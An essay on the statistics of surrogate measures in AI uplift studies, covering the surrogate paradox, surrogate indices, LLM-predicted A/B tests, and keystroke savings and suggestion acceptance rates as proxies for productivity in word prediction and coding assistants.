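The formula doesn't always give a proportion. Suppose AI raises accuracy by 12 points because people have more time to check, and lowers it by 8 because it supplies some wrong figures. The total effect is +4 and the effect at a fixed checking time is −8, so checking time "explains" 300% of the total effect. The result can also be 100% even when AI affects the outcome by routes that bypass the surrogate. If one such route helps and another does equal harm, the two effects cancel out, but they may not do so with the next version of the model.

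The estimate is very unstable when the total effect is small, because it is calculated by dividing by that effect. If the total effect is 8 points with a standard error of 4, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 15.8, and dividing by different values in that range can give very different answers. Many uplift studies are small enough to have this problem.

### A surrogate paradox

An imaginary trial of a research assistant has equal numbers of skilled and less skilled participants in each group.

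| | Minutes without AI | Correct without AI | Minutes with AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 40 | 90% | 30 | 80% |
| Less skilled | 80 | 50% | 50 | 45% |
| Average | 60 | 70% | 40 | 62.5% |

Faster people are more accurate in both groups, and AI cuts the average time by a third but lowers accuracy by 7.5 points. A researcher who recorded only time might wrongly conclude that AI had improved accuracy. Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox, in which the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

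*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule the paradox out. The first is that better surrogate values go with better outcomes, which is true here. The second is that the treatment improves the surrogate across its whole range, which is also true, since at any time limit at least as many people finish with AI as without it. The third is that treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value, which is false here. If we interpolate linearly between the two AI results, someone who takes 40 minutes with AI would be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 90% without AI. Researchers who record only time can't check the third condition, because it requires data on accuracy.

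A stronger correlation wouldn't have helped. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can occur even when researchers know that improving the surrogate improves the outcome on average. Epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three possible causes, which are summarised in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*. The treatment may affect the outcome directly, something else may influence both surrogate and outcome, or the treatment may change the surrogate in people for whom that change doesn't improve the outcome. The imaginary trial has the first two, because AI introduces errors and skill affects both speed and accuracy.

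The remaining cause is that people can differ both in how AI changes the surrogate and in how much the surrogate affects their results. Suppose the surrogate is time spent checking work, and AI gives experts ten more minutes each but leaves novices with five fewer because they struggle with prompts. With equal numbers of each, average checking time rises by 2.5 minutes. If experts gain nothing from extra checking and novices lose two points of accuracy for every minute they give up, average accuracy falls by five points.

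Whether the research assistant is worth using depends on the target outcome. With it, correct answers per hour rise from 1.35 to 1.60 for skilled people and from 0.375 to 0.54 for the others. The average rises by about 24%. (If each person does one task and the researcher divides all correct answers by all hours worked, the gain is 34%, because slow people then account for more of the hours.) But wrong answers per hour double, from about 0.26 to 0.53, so the assistant adds about 1.3 wrong answers for each extra correct one. An employer who can spot and discard wrong answers cheaply should welcome the assistant. If a wrong answer costs more than about 78% of what a correct one is worth, the employer is better off without it.

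Averages also hide how many people are worse off. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) studies cases in which a treatment harms some individuals despite favourable results on the surrogate, and derives limits on how many. Nobody in the imaginary trial attempts the same task both with and without AI, so the results can't show which people did worse because of it. But at least 7.5% of participants must have been wrong with AI when they would have been right without it. The share can't exceed 37.5%, the proportion who were wrong with AI.

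### Comparing effects across many studies

One trial gives one pair of effects, such as AI's effect on time and its effect on accuracy. To learn whether the first predicts the second, researchers need many trials that measured both. They can then fit a line:

effect on Y in trial i = a + b × (effect on S in trial i) + error in trial i.

The trial-level R² is the share of variation in effects on the target outcome that the line accounts for. It does not measure whether the surrogate predicts the outcome from one person to the next. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) recommends evidence at both the trial and individual levels.

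The evidence for using blood pressure as a stand-in measure is unusually good. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. But the relationship varied between classes of drug, and they say treatments that aren't drugs need separate evidence. The evidence is weaker in cancer research. In one review, for 52% of stand-in measures, treatment effects on the measure correlated at 0.7 or less with effects on survival. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation in survival effects.

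Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves that a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's conditions in every trial and still be useless for predicting effects in the next one. This could happen if AI affected accuracy only through time, but people used the saved time to check their work in some studies and to rush through something else in others. Conversely, a surrogate that fails Prentice's conditions might still predict effects across trials.

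#### The surrogate threshold effect

Once researchers have a line, they can calculate how large an effect on the surrogate has to be before it implies a benefit on the target outcome. They call this the surrogate threshold effect. Suppose past studies of drafting assistants give

predicted change in correct briefs per week = −5% + 0.5 × (percentage of time saved),

and 95% of new studies fall within 10 percentage points of the prediction. An assistant that saves 20% of the time has a predicted gain of 5%, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from −5% to +15%. Only at a saving of 30% does the whole range reach zero or above, so 30% is the threshold. A new study's estimate also has its own error, and a cautious reader would want its entire confidence interval to lie above 30%.

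Schultzberg, a statistician at Spotify, uses a version based on the probability of harm. His example is an AI customer support agent whose developers test each change on a set of sample tickets before releasing it. They want at most a 10% chance that a change they release makes the service worse. With a trial-level R² of 0.6 and the other values he assumes, they can release a change that improves the test score by at least 2.94 points and discard one that lowers it by at least 3.02. These rules settle only 20% of changes, and the rest still need an experiment with customers, even though an R² of 0.6 would be considered respectable in most published research.

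#### Noise and mixed studies

Past trials measure effects on both the surrogate and the outcome with error, which makes a good surrogate look worse than it is. In Schultzberg's example, 80% of the observed variation in effects on the surrogate is real, compared with 50% for the outcome, and the rest is noise. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed R² is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Researchers who know the standard errors of the past trials can correct for this.

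Combining different kinds of study can make a bad surrogate look good. If every study of writing found large time savings and large gains in output, and every study of programming found small ones, a line through all of them would slope steeply upwards even if time savings didn't predict gains in output within either field. Schultzberg constructs a case in which R² is zero in each of two groups and 0.81 when he pools them. Researchers therefore need to decide which studies belong together before they look at the results.

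Uplift research doesn't appear to have a collection of trials like the one for blood pressure. Studies differ in their tasks, participants and AI models, and a new model may not behave like the ones in earlier studies. A large trial with many tasks could partly make up for this if researchers treated each task as a small trial. AISI's pilot had only four tasks, which is too few to fit a useful line, and none of them showed a clear change in both time and quality.

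### The surrogate index

Companies often want to know how a change will affect revenue or customers years later. Athey and colleagues proposed combining several early measures into one prediction of the later outcome, which they call a surrogate index. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) explains, researchers first use data in which they can see the final outcome to estimate

μ(s, x) = average Y among people with surrogate values s and background characteristics x.

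They then calculate μ for everyone in a new experiment and compare the two groups' averages. In an uplift study, s might include time taken, edits to the AI's draft and sources opened, and x might include experience.

The method requires random assignment in the new experiment and two further assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that knowing who was treated does not help predict Y once s and x are known. The second, comparability, is that the relationship between (s, x) and Y is the same in the earlier data as in the new experiment. The earlier data must also include people with the surrogate values that occur in the new experiment, or the prediction becomes an extrapolation.

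The index can work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to predict revenue over 18 months and later compared the predictions with what happened. After the first month, the researchers couldn't distinguish the index's estimates of the treatment's effect from those based on actual revenue. Choosing which customers to target by maximising early revenue directly did not detectably improve on the existing policy.

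Many organisations use a simpler method, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls the "autosurrogate". They estimate the long-run effect on a metric from the short-run effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. Multiplying the time an AI saves by an hourly wage is much the same calculation, with the wage as the conversion factor. It assumes that workers turn each saved minute into ordinary output of ordinary quality.

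#### Why evidence from unaided work can fail

An index built from data on people working without AI can mispredict AI's effect on accuracy. Researchers may be tempted to build one because such data are usually plentiful. In the imaginary trial, unaided people who are 40 minutes faster are 40 points more accurate, or one point per minute. AI saves an average of 20 minutes, so the index predicts that accuracy will rise from 70% to 90%. Accuracy actually falls to 62.5%, which leaves a surrogate gap of 27.5 points. Part of the prediction is also an extrapolation, since no unaided person finished in 30 minutes.

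The index fails because AI affects accuracy in ways that don't depend on time spent. It may put a wrong figure in the draft, and that figure is wrong whether the analyst takes 30 minutes or 50. It also changes why people are fast. An unaided analyst who finishes early probably knows the filings well, while one with AI may not have opened them. Other measures can fail in the same way. Counts of code have risen faster than software releases, and scores for written plans may not reflect what novices can do in a laboratory.

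Using more early measures can help, because together they may capture more of the ways a treatment affects the final outcome. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that an index combining these measures can mislead even when they capture all of those ways, if something unobserved affects both the measures and the final outcome. For example, a change to a website might raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention, even though the two usually rise and fall together.

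A surrogate index works better when the data used to build it include people working with AI. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) simulated an index built on data from both the treatment and control groups, then added a treatment effect that bypassed the surrogate. Their estimate was off by only about 0.4 points for each point of that effect, because the fitted relationship absorbed the rest. An index built only on unaided work would miss the whole effect. The 0.4 figure is specific to their simulation, but including people with AI should help more generally.

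### Predicted clicks in place of real ones

Persson and colleagues at Spotify developed their method for A/B tests, which are online randomised trials that compare two versions of a product. Some companies hope to save time by asking an LLM to predict how users would respond instead of waiting for them to do so. The AI produces the surrogate in these tests, whereas it is the treatment in an uplift study, but the statistical problem is the same.

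They tested the idea on an archive from Upworthy, a news website that ran thousands of experiments with alternative headlines between 2013 and 2015. They selected 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Among real readers, question headlines reduced the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, predict the click rate of each headline ten times, and averaged the predictions.

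| Estimate | Effect of a question (percentage points) | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw LLM predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Calibrated by linear regression | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibrated by gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibrated by random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

Calibration means learning from real clicks how to convert the LLM's prediction into an expected click rate. When calibrated with random forests or gradient-boosted trees, two machine-learning methods that can fit curved relationships, the predictions still miss about a third of the real effect. Persson and colleagues say these methods close the gap because the remaining differences from the real effect are not statistically significant, but that is too generous because the data are too noisy to show how well the methods work. Based on the published test statistic, the random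 forest's estimate could plausibly be anything from about a fifth too large to more than four-fifths too small.

They also propose a test that can show surrogacy to be false. Researchers calibrate the surrogate on some past experiments, apply it to others, and check in each group whether the predictions are right on average. Linear regression failed, with an error 3.8 standard errors from zero, while the other two methods passed. But a surrogate that passes on old treatments can still fail on a new one. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* concludes that LLM predictions are hardest to trust for novel products, where companies would gain most from them. It also calls the Upworthy data a nearly ideal case, because the treatments were similar pieces of text and the outcome was a click.

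Schultzberg's paper uses the same archive and shows that a precisely measured surrogate can be useless. He had an LLM rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Across 183 pairs of headlines, only about 7% of the variation in the effects on these ratings was noise, but the corrected trial-level R² was 0.023. By his rule, an editor could skip the experiment only if a headline improved the rating by at least 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. This isn't surprising, since a clear headline may leave readers with less reason to click. A study that uses the polish of AI-assisted reports to judge their accuracy could have the same problem.

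### A procedure for uplift studies

Researchers should start by drawing the routes by which AI could affect the target outcome. For the analyst's brief, AI could improve accuracy by saving time, because an analyst who finishes early could check the figures. AI could also reduce accuracy by putting wrong figures in the draft or by leading the analyst to read less of the filings. The analyst's skill affects both time and accuracy. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* has three simple diagrams that researchers can compare with their own, in which the treatment affects the outcome entirely through the surrogate, affects it partly through the surrogate, or affects the surrogate and the outcome separately. If a route bypasses time, researchers can add a measure that captures it, such as the number of filings each analyst opens.

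Researchers should measure both the stand-in and the target outcome in a subsample. In a trial with 1,000 participants, software could log everyone's time while experts grade the briefs of 100 randomly chosen people from each group. The subsample has to include both groups, because the control group alone would only show how the two measures relate in work done without AI. Researchers should also choose the subsample at random before anyone has seen the briefs, because graders who pick the interesting ones will get a distorted estimate of the gap between the groups.

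How many briefs to grade depends on the cost of a wrong decision. Persson and colleagues recommend minimising

The expected total cost of a pilot and the decision based on it is the sum of two amounts. The first is the number of people in the pilot multiplied by the cost of each. The second is the number of people the decision affects, multiplied by the loss to each if the decision is wrong and by the probability that it is wrong.

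Grading more work makes sense when the decision will affect many people or when the AI differs from any in earlier studies. If the decision is whether a dangerous model needs more safeguards, the harm from a wrong choice will usually far outweigh the cost of grading.

The graded subsample gives a correction for the whole trial:

estimated effect on Y = effect on predicted Y in the whole trial + (average error with AI − average error without AI),

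where the error is a person's graded result minus the prediction from their surrogate. In the imaginary trial, the prediction rises by 20 points. Its average error is −27.5 points with AI and zero without, so the corrected effect is −7.5.

With 100 graded briefs per group, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −20 to +5 points. This range is enough to reject the predicted gain of 20 points but not to show that accuracy fell. The graded briefs alone would give a margin of about 13 points, so logging 1,000 people's time hardly helps. A surrogate that predicts the outcome only weakly can't replace much grading, even after correction. The experts would need to grade about 680 briefs per group to reduce the margin to five points using grades alone.

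If nobody can measure the target outcome, researchers should report bounds on the effect. The simplest method is to state how much AI could change the outcome in ways the stand-in doesn't capture. If time savings predict a 20-point gain in accuracy and these other effects could change accuracy by anything from −30 to 0 points, the total effect lies between −10 and +20. Readers who think −30 is too pessimistic can substitute their own figure, and they can see that accuracy falls overall only if the other effects lower it by more than 20 points.

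Bounds that assume almost nothing can be too wide to use. Persson and colleagues derived such a bound for cases where the surrogate data in the new experiment only partly overlap with the data used for calibration. On the Upworthy headlines, it allowed an error of up to 3.3 in the estimated effect on the click rate. Click rates lie between 0 and 1, so effects lie between -1 and 1 and the error can't exceed 2.

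Organisations that test one AI model after another need to keep checking that the surrogate still works. Schultzberg notes that once a company acts on the surrogate alone, it stops collecting the outcomes needed for that check. He suggests running full experiments on a random share of the changes the company would otherwise have approved. An AI developer could likewise measure the target outcome for a random selection of new models, including some that look safe on the surrogate.

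#### What to report

Medical researchers have agreed on what a trial should disclose when its main outcome is a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues wrote an extension of CONSORT, the standard checklist for trial reports, after surveying nearly 200 specialists and other interested people. A companion guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, covers trial plans and calls for an explicit statement that the trial uses a surrogate and a reason for the choice.

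Most of the CONSORT extension transfers easily to uplift studies:

| What the extension asks for | What an uplift report might state |
|---|---|
| The surrogate and the target outcome, named in the abstract | We measured minutes per brief in place of correct briefs per week |
| The reason for using a surrogate | Experts could not grade every brief within the budget |
| Evidence that the surrogate is valid, and valid in this setting | Experts graded 200 briefs for this AI model; we have no evidence for other models |
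| Whether the sample size is based on an effect large enough to predict a benefit | The trial can detect a 30% time saving, the surrogate threshold effect |
| Whether the trial could detect harms | Six weeks is too short to find errors that clients notice later |
| Plans to check the target outcome | We will grade the remaining briefs within a year |

Under the extension, researchers should also report whether they told participants before enrolment that the trial would use a surrogate to judge the treatment. Telling participants this is harder in an uplift study, because people who know they are being timed may hurry. One compromise is to tell participants that the study records several aspects of their work, explain the main measure afterwards, and describe this arrangement in the report. Manyara and colleagues couldn't find any trial report that met this item well, so medicine offers few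 examples to copy.

The extension sets a minimum for disclosure but doesn't prescribe a validation method or require changes to a study's design, so a study can comply by admitting that it has no evidence for its surrogate. Even that would be an improvement on past practice. Among medical trials published in 2005 and 2006 that used a surrogate as their main outcome, only 37 of 109 discussed whether it was valid.

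## Keystrokes saved and suggestions accepted

The number of keystrokes a writing tool saves is one of the easiest stand-in measures to obtain, because researchers can calculate it without recruiting participants. It comes from work on word prediction for disabled people. A similar measure for coding assistants is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. Experiments have compared both measures with the time people take to complete tasks.

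### What the formula counts

Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021), in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, define

keystroke savings = key presses avoided by using suggestions / characters in the text.

One example is the phrase "the rationale behind the decision", which has 34 characters, counting a space after each word. The right suggestion for "the" appears after one letter, and the right one for "behind" only after five. Someone who accepts each correct suggestion as soon as it appears saves 17 of the 34 key presses, or 50%.

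A program can simulate this ideal typist. It enters an existing text letter by letter and selects the next word as soon as it appears in the list of suggestions. No human is needed because the text already determines which suggestions are right. The result is an upper limit on keystrokes saved, since the simulated typist makes no typing errors and never overlooks a suggestion.

The definition leaves out the tap that selects a suggestion. Roy and colleagues chose this so that they could compare interfaces that need different numbers of actions to accept a word. Their phrase needs five of these taps, and counting them would cut the saving from 50% to 35%. Other researchers do count them, so savings from two studies are comparable only if both used the same rule.

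The keystroke savings formula also doesn't account for how suggestions change what people write. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos had people write image captions using different kinds of predictive text. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system hadn't predicted. The formula compares the keystrokes used for such a caption with those needed to type the same caption letter by letter, but without suggestions the writer might have produced a longer and more specific one. If suggestions push people towards predictable wording, the measured savings go up even though the caption may be worse.

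### The time it leaves out

Suppose that typing a key takes k seconds, suggestions save a share s of the keys, and inspecting suggestions adds c seconds for each key the person still types. A text of N characters takes N × k seconds without prediction and N × (1 − s) × (k + c) seconds with it. Prediction is therefore faster only if

c < k × s / (1 − s).

For a text of 100 characters, with 40% of keys saved and 0.15 seconds of inspection per remaining key, the results depend heavily on how fast the person types:

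| Typist | Seconds per key | Time without prediction | Time with prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 20 s | 21 s | +5% |
| Slow | 1 | 100 s | 69 s | −31% |
| Very slow, such as someone typing with their eyes | 4 | 400 s | 249 s | −38% |

All three people save the same number of keystrokes. Under these assumptions, the break-even typing speed is 0.225 seconds per key, or about 53 words a minute.

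Rearranging the formula gives the share of time saved as s − (1 − s) × c/k. The second term, the surrogate gap, is 45 percentage points for the fast typist and 9 for the slow one. As keys take longer to press, the gap shrinks and keystroke savings become a good estimate of time saved.

The model treats c as fixed, although people can ignore suggestions that aren't worth reading. It also assumes that people already know what they want to write, as in a copying task. When they are composing, a good suggestion may save them from thinking of the words, which would make c smaller or even negative.

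Interactive machine translation can add reading time while also saving a translator some of the work of composing. The software proposes the rest of a sentence and revises its proposal whenever the translator corrects something. Suppose a translator who takes 0.2 seconds per key press needs only 10 key presses for a 100-character sentence. Typing time falls from 20 seconds to 2. If each proposal takes 5 seconds to read, however, the total rises to 17 seconds with three proposals and 22 with four. But the original 20 seconds covers only typing, and a good proposal also saves some of the work of composing the sentence. A trial would have to time the whole job to find out which effect is larger, and it would also have to check the translations.

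### Word prediction in experiments

In *Word Prediction and Communication Rate in AAC*, Trnka, McCaw and colleagues measured all the quantities in the model. AAC (augmentative and alternative communication) includes devices that speak what a person types. They recruited 28 adults without motor impairments and slowed their typing with an on-screen keyboard that ignored any key pressed within 1.5 seconds of the previous one. Each participant copied transcripts of phone conversations in three sessions, one without prediction, one with a basic predictor and one with an advanced predictor that took the preceding words into account.

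| | No prediction | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible keystroke savings | | 25.5% | 55.6% |
| Actual keystroke savings | | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Seconds per key press | 2.26 | 2.59 | 2.95 |
| Added cost per key press (c) | | 0.33 s | 0.69 s |
| Break-even cost | | 0.56 s | 2.46 s |
| Words per minute | 5.15 | 5.62 | 8.17 |

Both predictors added less time than the break-even amount, and they made people 9% and 59% faster. A designer who used the possible savings from a simulation and assumed that inspecting the predictions took no time would have forecast gains of 34% and 125%.

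The model's almost perfect fit to these results isn't evidence for it, because total time is the number of key presses multiplied by the average time per press, so figures from the same sessions have to agree. The doubling of c with the better predictor is more informative. People used 94% of the savings available from the advanced predictor and 78% of those from the basic one, probably because they looked at the list more often when it was more useful. A designer therefore can't assume that a value of c measured with one predictor will hold for another.

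To test a model properly, researchers have to use it to predict people's speed from values measured elsewhere. Levine and Koester (1994), in *Validation of a keystroke-level model for a text entry system*, did this with a more detailed model of word prediction. The model's forecast of the improvement in speed was off by 11 percentage points for able-bodied people and by 53 for people with spinal cord injuries, whom the software was meant to help.

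A related experiment by the same two researchers suggests why. According to Trnka and colleagues, participants typed with a head stick or a hand splint, and the researchers told them when to read the list of predicted words. Some read it after every key press, while others ignored it for the first two letters of each word. Prediction moderately sped up people without impairments but drastically slowed people with spinal cord injuries. The injured participants were experts at typing letter by letter with this equipment, and with prediction they slowed to the pace of the novices. Because they already typed faster than the novices without prediction, each saved keystroke helped them less.

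Trnka and colleagues think such instructions explain some of the disappointing results, because people normally decide for themselves when a list is worth reading. In another example they give, a single user had to scan 15 predictions repeatedly and saved nearly 50% of keystrokes without a significant gain in speed. Participants in their own study could use or ignore the list.

Still, neither free choice nor training guarantees a benefit. In *Influence of training protocols on text input speed on a computer* (2019), a French randomised trial, people with tetraplegia learned to use word prediction, some with an occupational therapist and others at home. *In-person training improves assistive technology outcomes*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports that after a month the therapist-trained group typed 13.5 words a minute with prediction and 14.7 without it. At 14.7 words a minute,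 each key takes about 0.8 seconds, close to the slow typist's time in the model. Slow typing alone evidently isn't enough for prediction to increase speed, perhaps because these users also take longer to inspect a list.

*Learning and performance of able-bodied individuals using scanning systems* found that word prediction did not significantly improve speed, even with a very slow input method. Able-bodied people selected letters by row and column in ten consecutive trials with prediction and ten without. The study suggests that the time spent using prediction cancelled out the time saved by making fewer keystrokes.

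#### Phones and ordinary keyboards

*A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (Quinn and Zhai, 2016) tested a phone keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when they passed a probability threshold. With more suggestions, participants made fewer keyboard actions but took longer on average. They also preferred having more suggestions, so measuring only keystrokes and satisfaction would have favored the slower keyboard.

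Roy and colleagues tested how the accuracy of word suggestions affects typing. They had 36 people copy text on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone, and controlled accuracy by deciding in advance when each correct word would appear. When suggestions were more accurate, people used them more often and were much more satisfied, but they typed faster only at the highest level of accuracy, and only on the tablet and phone. A person's normal typing speed predicted their use of suggestions better than the device did. Fast typists could have saved just as many keystrokes as slow ones but accepted fewer suggestions, as one would expect if checking suggestions takes them more time than it saves.

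### SpeakFaster: the same savings at different speeds

Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison in *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication*. They built SpeakFaster, a Google system for people who type with their eyes, such as those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually takes away muscle control. The user types the first letter of each word, and an LLM proposes whole phrases, so "ishpitb" can become "I saw him play in the bedroom". If no proposal is right, the user can spell out a word or replace a wrong one.

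In simulation, SpeakFaster saved 65.7% of keystrokes, compared with 48.2% for Google's phone keyboard, Gboard. The keystroke count included every selection and menu action. SpeakFaster's saving is about 36% larger than Gboard's, although the paper's abstract reports 57%.

Cai and colleagues then tested the system on 19 people without disabilities, who typed by hand on a phone. Compared with Gboard, SpeakFaster raised keystroke savings by 56 percentage points when people copied scripted replies and by 45 points when they composed their own. Overall, they typed no faster. Average speed rose by 13% with the script and fell by 10% without it. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between them was. People seem to have found it hard to compose a reply and work out its abbreviation at the same time.

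Longer gaps between key presses offset the benefit of typing less. The gaps grew by 52% in scripted conversations and by 87% in unscripted ones. Picking the right phrase took three to six times as long as an ordinary gap, and longer phrases, which saved the most typing, took the longest.

The simulation predicted keystroke savings well. Simulated and actual savings had a correlation of 0.905 across the scripted replies and 0.636 across the unscripted ones. Most people saved fewer keystrokes than the simulation predicted because they made mistakes or changed their minds, and in several unscripted replies they pressed more keys than plain typing would have needed. But these correlations are based on sentences typed with one system, so they don't show that the simulation can predict which of two systems is faster.

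Two men with ALS who typed with their eyes had better results. One typed scripted replies at 6.54 words a minute with SpeakFaster and 4.05 with his usual kind of keyboard, a gain of 61%. In unscripted conversation his gain was 46%, which was not statistically significant. His keystroke savings on the scripted replies rose by only 13 points, from 23% to 36%, while savings rose by around 50 points for the phone users, who typed no faster. Each of his key presses took between 3.5 and 5 seconds, compared with about half a second on a phone.

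The other man typed 29% faster, at 10.4 words a minute compared with 8.1. This comparison is weaker because the 8.1 came from six months of everyday conversation and the 10.4 from 27 phrases in test dialogues. The difference could partly reflect what he was typing.

Prediction also raised typing speed in other studies of eye typing. In *Enhancing Hybrid Eye Typing Interfaces with Word and Letter Prediction* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), 12 participants averaged 5.48 words a minute with letter and word prediction and 3.39 without any. The paper also cites an earlier system on which prediction raised speed from 0.85 to 1.15 words a minute, while the median number of keystrokes per character rose slightly, from 1 to 1.03, so anyone judging that system by keystrokes alone would have thought it a failure.

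### Suggestions accepted in code editors

Companies that sell coding assistants can easily log how often programmers accept a suggestion:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted / suggestions shown.

The acceptance rate is an even more indirect measure of finished work than keystroke savings, because it counts a two-character suggestion as much as a whole function. The rate also depends on when the tool makes suggestions. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and programmers accept 20. Its developer then hides the 50 least promising ones, including four that programmers would have accepted. The rate rises from 20% to 32%, although programmers have lost four suggestions they wanted. They may still be better off because the tool interrupts them less, but the acceptance rate can't show whether they are.

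Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, tested whether acceptance tracks performance. They gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. One group had no AI. The others had either autocomplete, which suggests code as the person types, or a chat window. The study used seven LLMs across these conditions. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests.

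| Model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat messages with copied code | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) | Time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 4.2 | +10 s |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 3.3 | −64 s |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 | −78 s |

People accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b least often and rated it the least helpful, yet they worked much faster with it than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. Choosing between those two models by acceptance rate would therefore have meant choosing the one people worked more slowly with. The ratings and times combine autocomplete and chat.

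Each condition in the table had only about 25 to 35 people, so the difference between 5% and 9% acceptance could be chance. Among the three models, only GPT-3.5 gave a statistically significant time saving over no AI. The clearest contrast is in chat, where people finished tasks 22.8% faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%) but copied its code no more often. Mozannar and colleagues also excluded people who completed no tasks, which can bias the comparison.

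Two faults may explain why people disliked the better model. Over half of the comments about its autocomplete mentioned missing context, such as suggestions in the wrong programming language, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models'. These faults annoyed people without measurably slowing them down. Acceptance is also a poor measure of what programmers keep, because they often accept a suggestion just to see it with the editor's formatting, then delete it.

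Tracking accepted code over time gives a better measure. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the file, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the models' ranking by task time. With only three models, that agreement could easily be luck. A company could extend this by counting the characters that programmers keep, which would give long suggestions more weight. But the code they keep may still be wrong and, like keystroke savings, the count leaves out the time spent reading it.

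Performance on coding benchmarks, where a model works alone, was a somewhat better guide than acceptance to how much a model helped people, but people's gains weren't proportional to the models' scores. GPT-3.5's chat model scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b's on a standard test, yet people were only 8.3% faster with it, and the true difference could have been zero. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, possibly because 35 minutes was too short to show an effect.

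These models are old by the standards of 2026, and the results provide little evidence of how much current assistants help. Programmers can now hand whole tasks to an AI agent, which leaves no small suggestions to accept or reject. Companies now use other counts, such as lines of code or the share of code that AI wrote, but these have problems too.

### From keystrokes to the length of a conversation

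When an AI writes the whole text, keystroke savings approach 100% and no longer distinguish a good tool from a bad one. In *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, Hua (2026) predicts that checking AI output will replace producing text as the main constraint on office work. The essay is speculative, but checking the AI's output is also what slowed down phone users with SpeakFaster.

*From Task Success to Productive Success* offers a replacement for keystroke counts. It measures the cost of a session with an AI system in tokens, the word fragments that language models process:

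cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × AI's tokens.

The user's tokens stand for the effort of writing, and the AI's tokens for the effort of reading, which gets a lower weight because reading is faster. Each session's productivity score is its quality minus the combined effort, both measured in standard deviations from the average for that task.

Sessions with the same quality rating varied widely in how many weighted tokens they took. Among travel plans with the top rating, the lowest count was 854 and the highest was 60,324, about 70 times as many. These are extremes and don't describe typical sessions. Some users presumably wanted more complicated trips, and others may not have read everything the AI wrote. An AI model graded the work, so two sessions with the same grade were not necessarily equally good.

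More interaction went with better work on some tasks and worse work on others. The correlation between quality and the amount of interaction was +0.55 for summaries of related research, +0.27 for travel plans, −0.13 for analysing tables and −0.48 for making a chart from data. A long conversation may mean the user is refining a good draft or can't get the AI to fix a bad one. A company would therefore penalise useful work on research summaries if it rewarded short conversations, and encourage wasted effort on charts if it rewarded engagement.

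The same study compared the most and least productive quarters of sessions. The AI asked probing questions in 44% of its turns in the most productive quarter, compared with 27% in the least productive. Both groups averaged 1.81 such questions per session, and the rate was higher in the productive sessions because they were shorter. Since shorter sessions get a higher productivity score by definition, the comparison can't show that asking questions caused the better result.

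These data can't measure uplift either, because everyone worked with an AI. Token cost is more useful as a secondary outcome in a randomised trial, where it could help explain why two assistants that produce equally good work take different amounts of time.

### When fewer keystrokes are the goal

For someone who finds pressing keys painful or exhausting, saving effort is itself the goal. A fast typist with a hand injury might gladly take 21 seconds instead of 20 if it means pressing 60 keys instead of 100.

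Trnka and colleagues' participants found the advanced predictor much less tiring than either the basic one or typing without prediction. The participants had no impairments, so this is only indirect evidence about disabled users. But fatigue also slows people down over a day, and a session of under an hour would not show the speed gained by reducing it.

Pressing keys is only one kind of effort. *Analyzing the Impact of Cognitive Load in Evaluating Gaze-based Typing* (Sengupta, Sun and colleagues, 2017) compared three keyboards for eye typing that placed word suggestions in different positions. Neither speed nor keystroke savings differed significantly, but brain recordings suggested that the keyboard with the lowest average savings needed less mental effort. The study had only five participants, and its statistical test treated 150 typed sentences as independent, which overstates the certainty.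 The recordings also indicated more effort while people waited for the first sentence than while they typed, so it's doubtful whether they captured the effort of typing. Asking people how tired or sore they are would be simpler and probably closer to what matters to them.

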